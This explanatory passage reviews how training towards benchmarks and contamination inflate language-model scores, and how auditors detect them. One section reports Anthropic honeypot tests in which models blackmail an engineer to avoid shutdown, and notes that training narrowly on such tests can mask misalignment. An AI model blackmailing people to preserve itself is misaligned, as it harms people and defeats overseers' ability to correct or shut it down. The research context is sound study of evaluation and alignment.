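Practice for a test can also teach the skill it measures. In instruction following, a user attaches constraints to a request, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear three times. The standard test, IFEval, uses 25 templates for such constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a second test, IFBench, from 58 new constraints. Many leading models at the time scored above 80% on IFEval, but most scored below 50% on IFBench. The researchers concluded that developers had overfitted their models to the 25 templates. Some of the difference could also come from the researchers' choice of challenging constraints for IFBench.

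The researchers then trained models by reinforcement learning, using small programs to check whether each reply met its constraints. The training constraints were IFEval's 25 templates and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It also gives a transfer ratio for each of the other tests.

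| | Before | After | Change | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | +11.1 | – |
| IFBench (new constraints) | 25.5 | 44.6 | +19.1 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 84.3 | 83.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general helpfulness) | 33.5 | 21.3 | −12.2 | −1.1 |

The gain on IFBench was larger than the gain on IFEval, partly because the model already scored 81% on IFEval and had little room left to improve. On the probit scale, the two gains are almost equal. With either measure, the training clearly transferred to constraints the model had not been trained on. However, IFBench is only a partly independent control, because Pyatkin and colleagues designed the 29 new training constraints to teach copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests.

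The same training made the models better at obeying formatting rules (a ratio of 1.7) but worse at giving good general answers (a ratio of −1.1). Which ratio matters depends on what the reader of the score wants to know. Pyatkin and colleagues call the damage slight, but the fall on AlpacaEval 2 is larger than the rise on IFEval. They found that the trained models tend to prioritize the constraint over the task. For example, if asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, such a model will avoid repeating words even if that makes the recipe worse.

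Variety in the training data helped. Training on several constraints at once improved results on both tests, even when the training prompts combined more constraints than the test prompts did. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did consistently worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

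*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found much the same about pretraining text. Selecting web documents that resembled ten standard benchmarks weakened the models' broader ability. The researchers also trained models on documents that resembled 39 other, non-overlapping benchmarks. On the original ten, these models matched or beat models trained on conventionally filtered text. Targeting many different benchmarks therefore produced gains on benchmarks that had not been targeted. This targeting was much looser than generating imitations, because the selected documents were ordinary web pages that only moderately resembled any benchmark question.

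Results from reinforcement learning on puzzles and mathematics are mixed. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text on visual puzzles, such as jigsaws and rotated pictures. Training on one type of puzzle improved performance on that type and worsened it on the others. Training on a mixture improved performance on all of them, but the models had practised every type, so those gains don't demonstrate transfer. However, *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) lists a growing number of studies in which reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improved general reasoning and performance on multi-step tasks, or training on games and puzzles raised scores on reasoning benchmarks. Narrow training can therefore transfer quite far, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

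### Training towards an alignment test

Whether gains transfer also matters when a developer trains a model to behave well, because a safety test is useful only if good behaviour on the test indicates good behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with a set of "honeypot" tests. Each test puts the model in a fictional situation where it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The score is the share of trials in which the model does the unethical thing, so lower is better.

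Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented situations similar to the tests, with the assistant behaving properly in all of them. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

That is a success on the test itself, but training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The transfer ratio was therefore about zero. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They cite Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a real case. Anthropic trained it on situations of this kind, and its blackmail rate came close to zero, but in situations far from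 that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A very different dataset worked better. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic has written for it. The assistant is not in a dilemma itself and has no tools to misuse. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of imitation tests, and the model also had the best overall misbehaviour score in an audit. The quality of the answers mattered greatly, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer against the constitution.

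In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the broader data works because it teaches the reasons for good behaviour along with the behaviour, but they say they do not fully understand the effect. Most of their experiments used two of Anthropic's smaller models, and their audits cover a limited set of failures. Whatever explains the effect, the broader data looks nothing like the honeypots, so a low misbehaviour rate on the honeypots is still evidence of how the model behaves in situations it was not trained on.

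## Does training on the test task distort comparisons between models?

The researchers in those experiments controlled the training data, but people who compare released models usually don't know how much each developer trained towards the benchmark. If every developer had done so equally, the ranking could still be right even though all the scores were too high. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that differences in the amount of such training explained nearly all of the apparent advantage of models trained after November 2023 over earlier models that had used the same computing power.

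### Newer and older models at equal computing power

The study covers 56 *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not trained further to act as chat assistants. They have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The two main tests are GSM8K and MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

Newer models have often had more computing power behind them, so the researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They then fitted this equation:

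accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + error

Here *r* is the score from guessing and *C* is the compute. Accuracy stays at *r* up to a threshold *c*, then rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers chose November 2023 as the cutoff because developers' reports began to describe relevant practices around then. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results.

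Next, the researchers gave every model the same additional training for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 problems from two public mathematics collections for GSM8K. The advantage of newer models shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the training than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

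The fine-tuning settings could have favoured the older models. To check this, the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates on MMLU and left the older models on their original ones. The difference was still only about half a point. They also repeated the study on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, where the newer models' advantage fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

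### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the gap between older and newer models, training only some of the older models on practice data should produce a similar gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before November 2023 with copies they had fine-tuned on the same practice data. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the actual newer models did. The researchers expected this, because every copy had been trained on practice data and some newer models may not have been. When they fine-tuned both groups further, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

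A classifier trained to tell newer models from older ones using only their compute and accuracy was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. When the older models had been fine-tuned, it was right 52% and 53% of the time.

This shows that training on the test task is enough to produce such a gap, though it may not have been the actual cause, since better general training data might have produced the same scores.

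### The same questions in two formats

More direct evidence comes from the science test ARC-Challenge and from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Both usually use a "cloze" format, in which the prompt doesn't list the possible answers. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. MMLU's prompt lists four lettered options, and the model has to pick a letter.

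Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU in both formats. The table gives the difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and all three favour newer models. Both formats use the same questions and answers, so a model that had memorised them should usually do better in both, but newer models did better only when they had to choose a letter. They seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more of the answers.

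Fine-tuning on other questions let the older models catch up without showing them the test items. This suggests that the newer models' advantage did not come from memorising the letter of each correct option, which would help only in the multiple-choice format. These results are averages over many models, so some individual models may still have been contaminated.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), which tracked when facts became retrievable in different formats during training, supports the idea that knowing a fact and picking it from a list are separate skills. Sentence completion worked by 70,000 training steps, while multiple choice took 99,000. A model given a multiple-choice test between those two points would seem to lack knowledge that it could already use to complete a sentence.

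GSM8K has no multiple-choice options, so the format experiment does not cover it. There is therefore weaker evidence that newer models did better on GSM8K because they had trained on the test task, even though their lead over older models was larger there.

### Rankings, progress and emergence

Giving every model the same fine-tuning changed a model's rank on MMLU by 4.8 places on average, and by as many as 16. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 family was ahead of both Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored close to chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Pythia's training data probably contained little that resembled the tests, so its low scores before fine-tuning reflected a lack of similar training material more than a poor design.

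To measure progress since November 2023, the researchers drew one curve through the best accuracy at each level of compute for older models and another for all models. The area between the curves represents the improvement. After equal fine-tuning, that area shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

The area between the curves measures only progress per unit of pretraining compute. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar compute but about a ninth of the parameters, which makes it much cheaper to run. The area does not include that improvement for users.

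The results also bear on *emergence*, in which models stay near chance up to a certain size and then improve quickly. Emergence matters for forecasting because the scores of small models seem not to predict those of larger ones. On MMLU, older models began to beat chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to beat chance at 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variance before fine-tuning and 95% after it. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on 320,000 examples lowered the threshold from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹.

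The sharp rise on MMLU remained even with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Other researchers had recommended smoother measures like this because they argued that emergence is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Changing the test format had more effect. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag showed clear emergence as multiple-choice tests but none in the cloze format. At least some of the sudden improvement on these tests was therefore in handling the multiple-choice format, while the models' underlying knowledge grew more steadily.

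### Does the fine-tuning erase real differences?

Equal fine-tuning could also make models look alike by giving the weaker ones abilities that the stronger ones already had. Suppose one pupil has learned algebra and another has not, and both take a long algebra course before the exam. If they then get the same mark, we can infer something about how well they learn, but the mark doesn't show that the first pupil knew more algebra before the course.

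Older models are unlikely to have caught up on MMLU by learning the facts it tests, because the practice questions were mostly reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) criticises the practice questions for this mismatch. For GSM8K, however, the practice consisted of hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems, so it may well have taught the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

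Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that a model's date affects its compute, its practice on the test task and possibly its accuracy in other ways. They treat the fine-tuning as setting every model's practice to the same level. This works only if fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as practice during pretraining, and if there is enough of it that earlier practice no longer matters. They also assume that the effects of practice and date on accuracy simply add together. Under these assumptions, they attribute any advantage that disappears after fine-tuning to practice. But an advantage in mathematical ability would also disappear if the fine-tuning happened to teach that ability.

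The estimates are also consistent with some real progress. With the effect of practice removed, the newer models' estimated advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The 95% interval for GSM8K therefore runs from about −6 to +6 points, which excludes a real advantage of 19 points but not one of 5.

On five harder benchmarks, the same fine-tuning removed less of the advantage. The table gives the lead of newer models in percentage points.

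| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH (level 5) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The remaining leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH are statistically significant. They could reflect real progress, or the practice questions may have been a poor match for these tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead after fine-tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant. That suggests the practice questions were a poor match, but it also shows a weakness of the method, because whenever a gap remains, someone can argue that better practice data would have closed it.

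Equal fine-tuning does not erase every difference. Models with more compute still scored much higher afterwards, and compute predicted accuracy better than before.

### Do benchmarks agree more after equal practice?

If equal practice on a benchmark reveals something general about models, different benchmarks should rank them more similarly after that practice. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026; first posted in July 2025) tested this by fine-tuning 61 models separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

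They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed, on average, on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a weaker form of practice, raised the average only to 0.61.

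Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuning had created these rankings. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well each model predicted recent text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and research abstracts. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the fine-tuning seems to have revealed existing differences. For instruction-tuned models, agreement was much weaker (τ = 0.51).

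Much of the improvement in agreement comes from comparisons between models of very different sizes, which are easy to rank. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked more than a third of model pairs in opposite orders. Among those with 9 to 10 billion, it rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Someone choosing between two models that cost about the same to run would therefore benefit less than the headline figure suggests. The choice of benchmarks may also have raised agreement slightly, since Zhang and colleagues excluded five on which more than a fifth of the models had not improved with fine-tuning.

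They call what they measure a model's "potential", and recommend measuring it for people who plan to adapt a model to their own task. Someone who will use the model as released needs to know how it performs without the extra training.

### What would developers do in response?

A developer who knows that the organiser will fine-tune every model could still train towards the test beforehand. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this as a game. Each developer has a model of fixed quality, can pay for extra training on the benchmark, and earns a reward that depends on the model's rank.

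A game-theoretic proof shows that an ordinary leaderboard generally has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no developer could do better by changing only its own effort. Suppose the developer in second place trains just enough to overtake the leader, and the leader responds with a little more training. Eventually one of them finds the contest too expensive and stops. The other can then save money by cutting back, which makes it worthwhile for the developer that stopped to start again.

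If the organiser fine-tunes every model first, further training on the task raises scores much less. Under certain conditions, the game between developers then has exactly one equilibrium, in which no developer does any extra training and the models are ranked by quality. In a case study of one benchmark, after the organiser had given each model 3,000 training steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. This result also supports the assumption that the benefit of training on the task levels off.

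The proof represents quality as a single number. Chen and colleagues allow a model to have several abilities, but they combine these using weights specific to the benchmark. The ranking is then correct for the mix of abilities the benchmark tests, which may differ from the mix the target tasks need.

### Reasoning models

Equal fine-tuning is harder to apply to reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, because the result depends heavily on the source of the solutions used for training. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points. Someone comparing two models could therefore reach a different conclusion about which is better by choosing a different dataset.

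Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer, and uses reinforcement learning in two stages.

1. The model practises on that one question until it has learned the expected format.
2. The model then answers each benchmark question 32 times. The researchers treat the most common answer as correct and reward the model for giving it.

The second stage uses the test questions but not their answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The models scored nearly the same on each half.

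Researchers applied a two-stage training method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had trained further to reason. According to those teams' papers, their versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models had received the two-stage training, that lead almost vanished. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on MATH500. The base version scored 0.6% and the version trained to reason scored 50.0%, but after the two-stage training they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

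Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. The second stage of training supports this, because it rewards a model only for agreeing with its own most common answer, which mostly strengthens what the model could already do. However, the base model also received reinforcement learning on mathematics, similar to the training that had produced several of the trained versions. The comparison therefore shows that a base model can catch up with little outside help, but it does not show that the original training was useless.

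DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the solutions of a much stronger model, kept its lead after equal preparation. It did so even though the researchers limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may disadvantage a model that writes long solutions. This is evidence that equal preparation does not simply erase real differences between reasoning models.

The method's voting works poorly for programming, because two correct programs can look completely different. It can also fail if a model starts out too weak. On a test of clinical diagnosis, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because consistent answers were enough to earn the reward. In a trial on GSM8K, the full procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while conventional fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

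### Closed models and current models

Every version of equal preparation requires the evaluator to train the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers do not make this easy, and that many newer benchmarks come without training data. In the original study, fine-tuning also lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 and four other models, including Llama 3 8B, until the researchers reduced the learning rate. An evaluator who can't adjust the learning rate for a closed model could make the model worse and mistake the result for a lack of ability.

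The models in these studies are also old or small by current standards. The newest in the original study date from June 2024. The follow-up used models released before 2025 with at most 14 billion parameters, and Wang and Heckel tested small open models. The 7-point and 19-point gaps therefore reflect a period when some developers had begun to train towards these tests and others had not.

Indirect evidence suggests that recent models can still differ greatly in how well prepared they are for a given test. In the MuSR experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B still gained a lot from training on similar problems. Developers can also build this preparation into pretraining on a large scale. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* uses a fast classifier to score a whole collection of web text by its likely similarity to benchmark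 questions, and by default keeps only the top 10%. If leading developers all do this to a similar extent, the rankings of their models may be less distorted than those of 2023 and 2024, but outsiders cannot check this without access to the models' weights or training data.

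## Can an outside audit tell contamination from distribution targeting?

An auditor can search the training data for test items, check whether the model has memorised them, or compare its scores on different sets of problems. The first two methods can sometimes prove contamination, but they can't prove distribution targeting, which doesn't require training on test items. Auditors have to infer targeting from a pattern of scores that other causes can also produce.

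### Searching the training data

Most developers use text-overlap filters, which flag any training document that shares a long enough run of text with a test item. GPT-3's developers looked for runs of 13 words and GPT-4's for runs of 50 characters. The filters are fast and don't require the model, but they require the training data, so outsiders can use them only on the few models whose data is public.

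Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* how easily contamination gets past such filters. They had a strong language model reword test questions until the overlap check no longer flagged them, then trained small models on the results. Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions gave a score of 80.9%. These are extreme cases, since the MMLU models went through the reworded test 16 times. The filters also raise false alarms. Two algebra questions about different theorems can match just because they share the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

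Embedding search can find reworded items because it compares meanings, but it needs a threshold for how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Questions about American history all resemble each other, so a threshold loose enough to catch a reworded question will also flag different questions on the same topic. Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4 judge the closest matches to each test item, much as Spiesberger and colleagues later did for Olmo 3. They found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 generated.

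That finding matters for developers who only mean to target the distribution, because a generator that has memorised test items can contaminate the training data with reworded copies. If the generator is independent of the test items, an overlap filter will usually find nothing. An embedding search will find many near matches, but they don't show whether the training problems are solved the same way as the test problems. Comparing gradients, as Thankaraj and colleagues did, is somewhat better at showing this.

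### Checking for memorised items

A *canary string* is a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in the files they publish. Developers can then filter out documents that contain it, and an auditor can give a model the first half and see whether it completes the rest. Nobody could guess the string, so a correct completion shows that the model trained on a document containing it, though that document may only have been a web page that quoted the string. A failed completion proves little, because people often copy test questions to other sites without the string. A model trained on imitations of the benchmark would also fail to complete the string.

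Membership tests use the probability that a model assigns to the test items, which tends to be higher for text it has trained on. The auditor needs access to these probabilities and must decide how high is suspicious. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) points out that most such methods need a separate threshold for each model and benchmark, and setting one requires items known to be clean. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) notes that later stages of training can obscure the signal. Targeting could also cause a false alarm, since a model trained on a hundred thousand imitations of GSM8K would probably assign a high probability to any problem in that style.

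Recitation is much stronger evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models keep writing after they had answered a test question, and counted another item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, the model that recited HumanEval, also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced less than 1%. Marking every leaked item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items anyway, but it also misses items that a model memorised and did not recite.

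Even a model's ability to recite test items can be misleading evidence of contamination if the items are related. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model can write the second sentence after seeing the first. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of the benchmark, but the researchers do not count this as leakage.

An auditor can check whether an agent's output mentions hidden grading rules. On 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Some of these could be good guesses. For example, one task asked for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, and the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, but textbooks give similar ranges. Leakage is harder to dismiss in another case, where a team edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the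 model still followed the old rule.

### The item-order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test with a guaranteed rate of false alarms. Suppose a benchmark's makers put the items in random order before publishing them. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to assign a higher probability to that order than to any other. The auditor calculates the probability of the whole file in its published order and in *m* shuffled orders. The p-value is

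*p* = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (*m* + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, so the full version divides the file into pieces. It compares the probability of each piece's published order with the average for several shuffled orders, then uses a t-test across the pieces to check whether the published order is consistently more probable.

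Oren and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters after mixing ten test sets of about 1,000 items each into its training data. Their method reliably detected test sets that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models.

The test's null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark items. This is true of a model that only targeted the distribution, so the test's guarantee on false alarms applies to it. But a contaminated model can pass too. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that shuffling the items before training can defeat the test. The test also misses adaptive overfitting, because a model's score doesn't depend on the order of the items. It needs the model's probabilities as well, and Haimes and colleagues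 observed in 2024 that providers such as OpenAI no longer supplied the ones their work required.

The guarantee fails if the published order was not random. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the test on models with about 7 billion parameters and flagged several multilingual benchmarks, including XQuAD, which has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, its order is more predictable than a shuffled one even to a model that was not trained on it, so the XQuAD result may not show contamination.

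### Two twin test sets

Finding test items in the training data does not show how much they raised the score. To measure that, researchers can write a twin, a new set of items made by the same method as the originals and kept private. The auditor only needs to be able to run the model. If the twin matches the original population exactly, it serves as a private split.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a benchmark designed to match GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the quality checks, which required a second person to reach the same answer independently. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers kept 1,205 of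 these problems to make the answers about as large as in GSM8K.

They then checked in three ways how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

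Some later models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. With sets of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points for a model that solves three quarters of the problems, so chance does not explain the largest drops. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. The affected models could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k.

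Zhang and colleagues doubt that contamination explains all of the drops in score. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. A Mistral model trained with the Math-Shepherd method had one of the largest drops, yet assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their developers reported that the training data included a few GSM8K items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected data resembling the benchmark or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

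Collecting similar data is distribution targeting, which can produce a gap only if the original differs from its twin in some way that the training data imitates. Haimes and colleagues found signs of such a difference in the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time, which a classifier could tell from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance.

They rewrote the items in their own twin of TruthfulQA's non-adversarial misconceptions until it passed four tests of similarity. Old models had to find both sets about equally hard, the meanings had to be similarly spread out, and neither a classifier nor human judges could reliably tell the sets apart. The classifier was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When shown three items, people picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

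Among the 20 models tested, GPT-3.5 scored 13.1 points lower on the new items, GPT-4 11.1 points and Mistral 7B 8.5. So commercial models were affected here, unlike on GSM1k. The four tests detected no difference, but they could have missed a moderate mismatch in difficulty, because the margin of error on that comparison was 7 to 8 points for two of the three old models.

### How a mismatch imitates contamination

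Suppose 30% of a benchmark's problems are long, but 50% are long in the twin that was meant to match it. The table gives invented scores, in percent, for three models that have seen neither set.

| | Short problems | Long problems | Benchmark | Twin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Middling model | 95 | 75 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 4.0 |
| Leading model | 99 | 95 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 0.8 |

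Only the middling model appears contaminated. GSM1k's results show the same general pattern. The old models would not have exposed the mismatch because they fail at nearly everything. Haimes and colleagues recognised this problem, so they gave their old models worked examples and extra attempts to raise their scores.

A mismatch should affect models of similar ability about equally, so an auditor can look for models that drop more than their peers. Zhang and colleagues found that some models scored well below others on the new test despite having similar GSM8K scores. These uneven drops are better evidence of overfitting than the average drop.

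Dekoninck and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test.

1. Run a group of reference models on the original benchmark and on a second test.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the second test.
3. Run the suspect model on both, and subtract the predicted original score from the actual one.
4. Repeat the calculation on resampled models and items to see whether the excess could be due to chance.

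In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the second test, so its predicted score on the original is 37%. It actually scores 72%, 35 points higher than predicted.

The second test can be a reworded version of the benchmark, a set of new items like the old ones, or a different benchmark of the same ability. Dekoninck and colleagues call an excess over any of these "contamination", but the likely cause of the excess depends on which second test was used. To check the method, they fine-tuned 61 models on half of a benchmark, using either the original items or reworded ones. With new items as the second test, the method detected 98% of these models and closely estimated the true gap in scores between the trained and untrained halves.

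Dekoninck and colleagues then tested released models. Mistral 7B had an 8-point excess on GSM8K relative to new items, in line with the GSM1k results. Three models near the top of a public leaderboard had an excess of about 9 points. The paper suggests that selection could explain their excess, since the leaderboard listed thousands of models. If 5,000 equally good models took a test the size of GSM8K, luck would put the top scorer about 5 points above its true accuracy, so repeated tuning or contamination would have to explain the rest.

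Phi-2 had an excess of 36 points on GSM8K relative to MathQA, another mathematics test. MathQA requires an immediate multiple-choice answer, while GSM8K lets the model work through the problem first. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference in format, combined with Phi-2's small size and its training on reasoning, explains the result, so the excess may not be a sign of extreme targeting.

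The method measures only how far a model differs from the reference models. If all the models have trained towards the benchmark to the same extent, none will have an excess. The new items are also a weak substitute for a private split, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them in imitation of the old ones. A model trained on other GPT-4 Turbo imitations might do unusually well on the new items, which would hide a gap.

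### Newer audits

Newer models may have trained on either twin set. Parts of Haimes and colleagues' set went online in 2024, so they guarantee it only for models whose training data ends before that year, and Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) avoids this problem by building new private tests from six-month batches of recent research papers. Models must put shuffled passages back in order, fill in gaps or predict what comes next. These tests are not twins of any older benchmark, though, so a low score on them does not measure a sampling gap.

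MaxxBench, from October 2026, is closer to a twin because it alters existing programming tasks. Comparing an agent with several others of similar ability, as in ConStat, would help show how much of its drop in score on the altered tasks comes from the tasks' difficulty.

Contamination also affects leading models' benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company would stop using this popular set of programming tasks, which it had published in August 2024. The article reports faulty tests and evidence of leakage into training data, and discusses GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The clean results for leading models on GSM1k may therefore not hold for newer models and tests.

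### Rewording the items

Rewording a question takes less work than writing a twin. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion parameters scored 6 to 10 points lower on paraphrased science questions than on the originals. The models may have memorised the original wording. But a paraphrase can also be less clear than the original, and some models are sensitive to wording even in questions they have never seen.

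A score that doesn't drop is no easier to interpret, because a model can still use what it learned from test items after they are reworded. Singh demonstrated this with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each showed a key and four possible values, and a private list gave the correct value for each key. The task gave no clue to the answer, so a model that had not trained on the list could only guess. Singh trained one copy of each model on half of the list and another copy on the other half, then compared the two copies on every task.

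Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks, 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks that used a different database structure or programming interface. The design makes the gain more likely to carry over, because the correct value for each key stayed the same in every version. The experiment is therefore a better model of a leaked answer key than of a memorised passage of text.

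### Reading the pattern of scores

The table shows what each cause of a high score would produce on its own. "High" means about as high as the public score predicts, after correcting for differences in difficulty.

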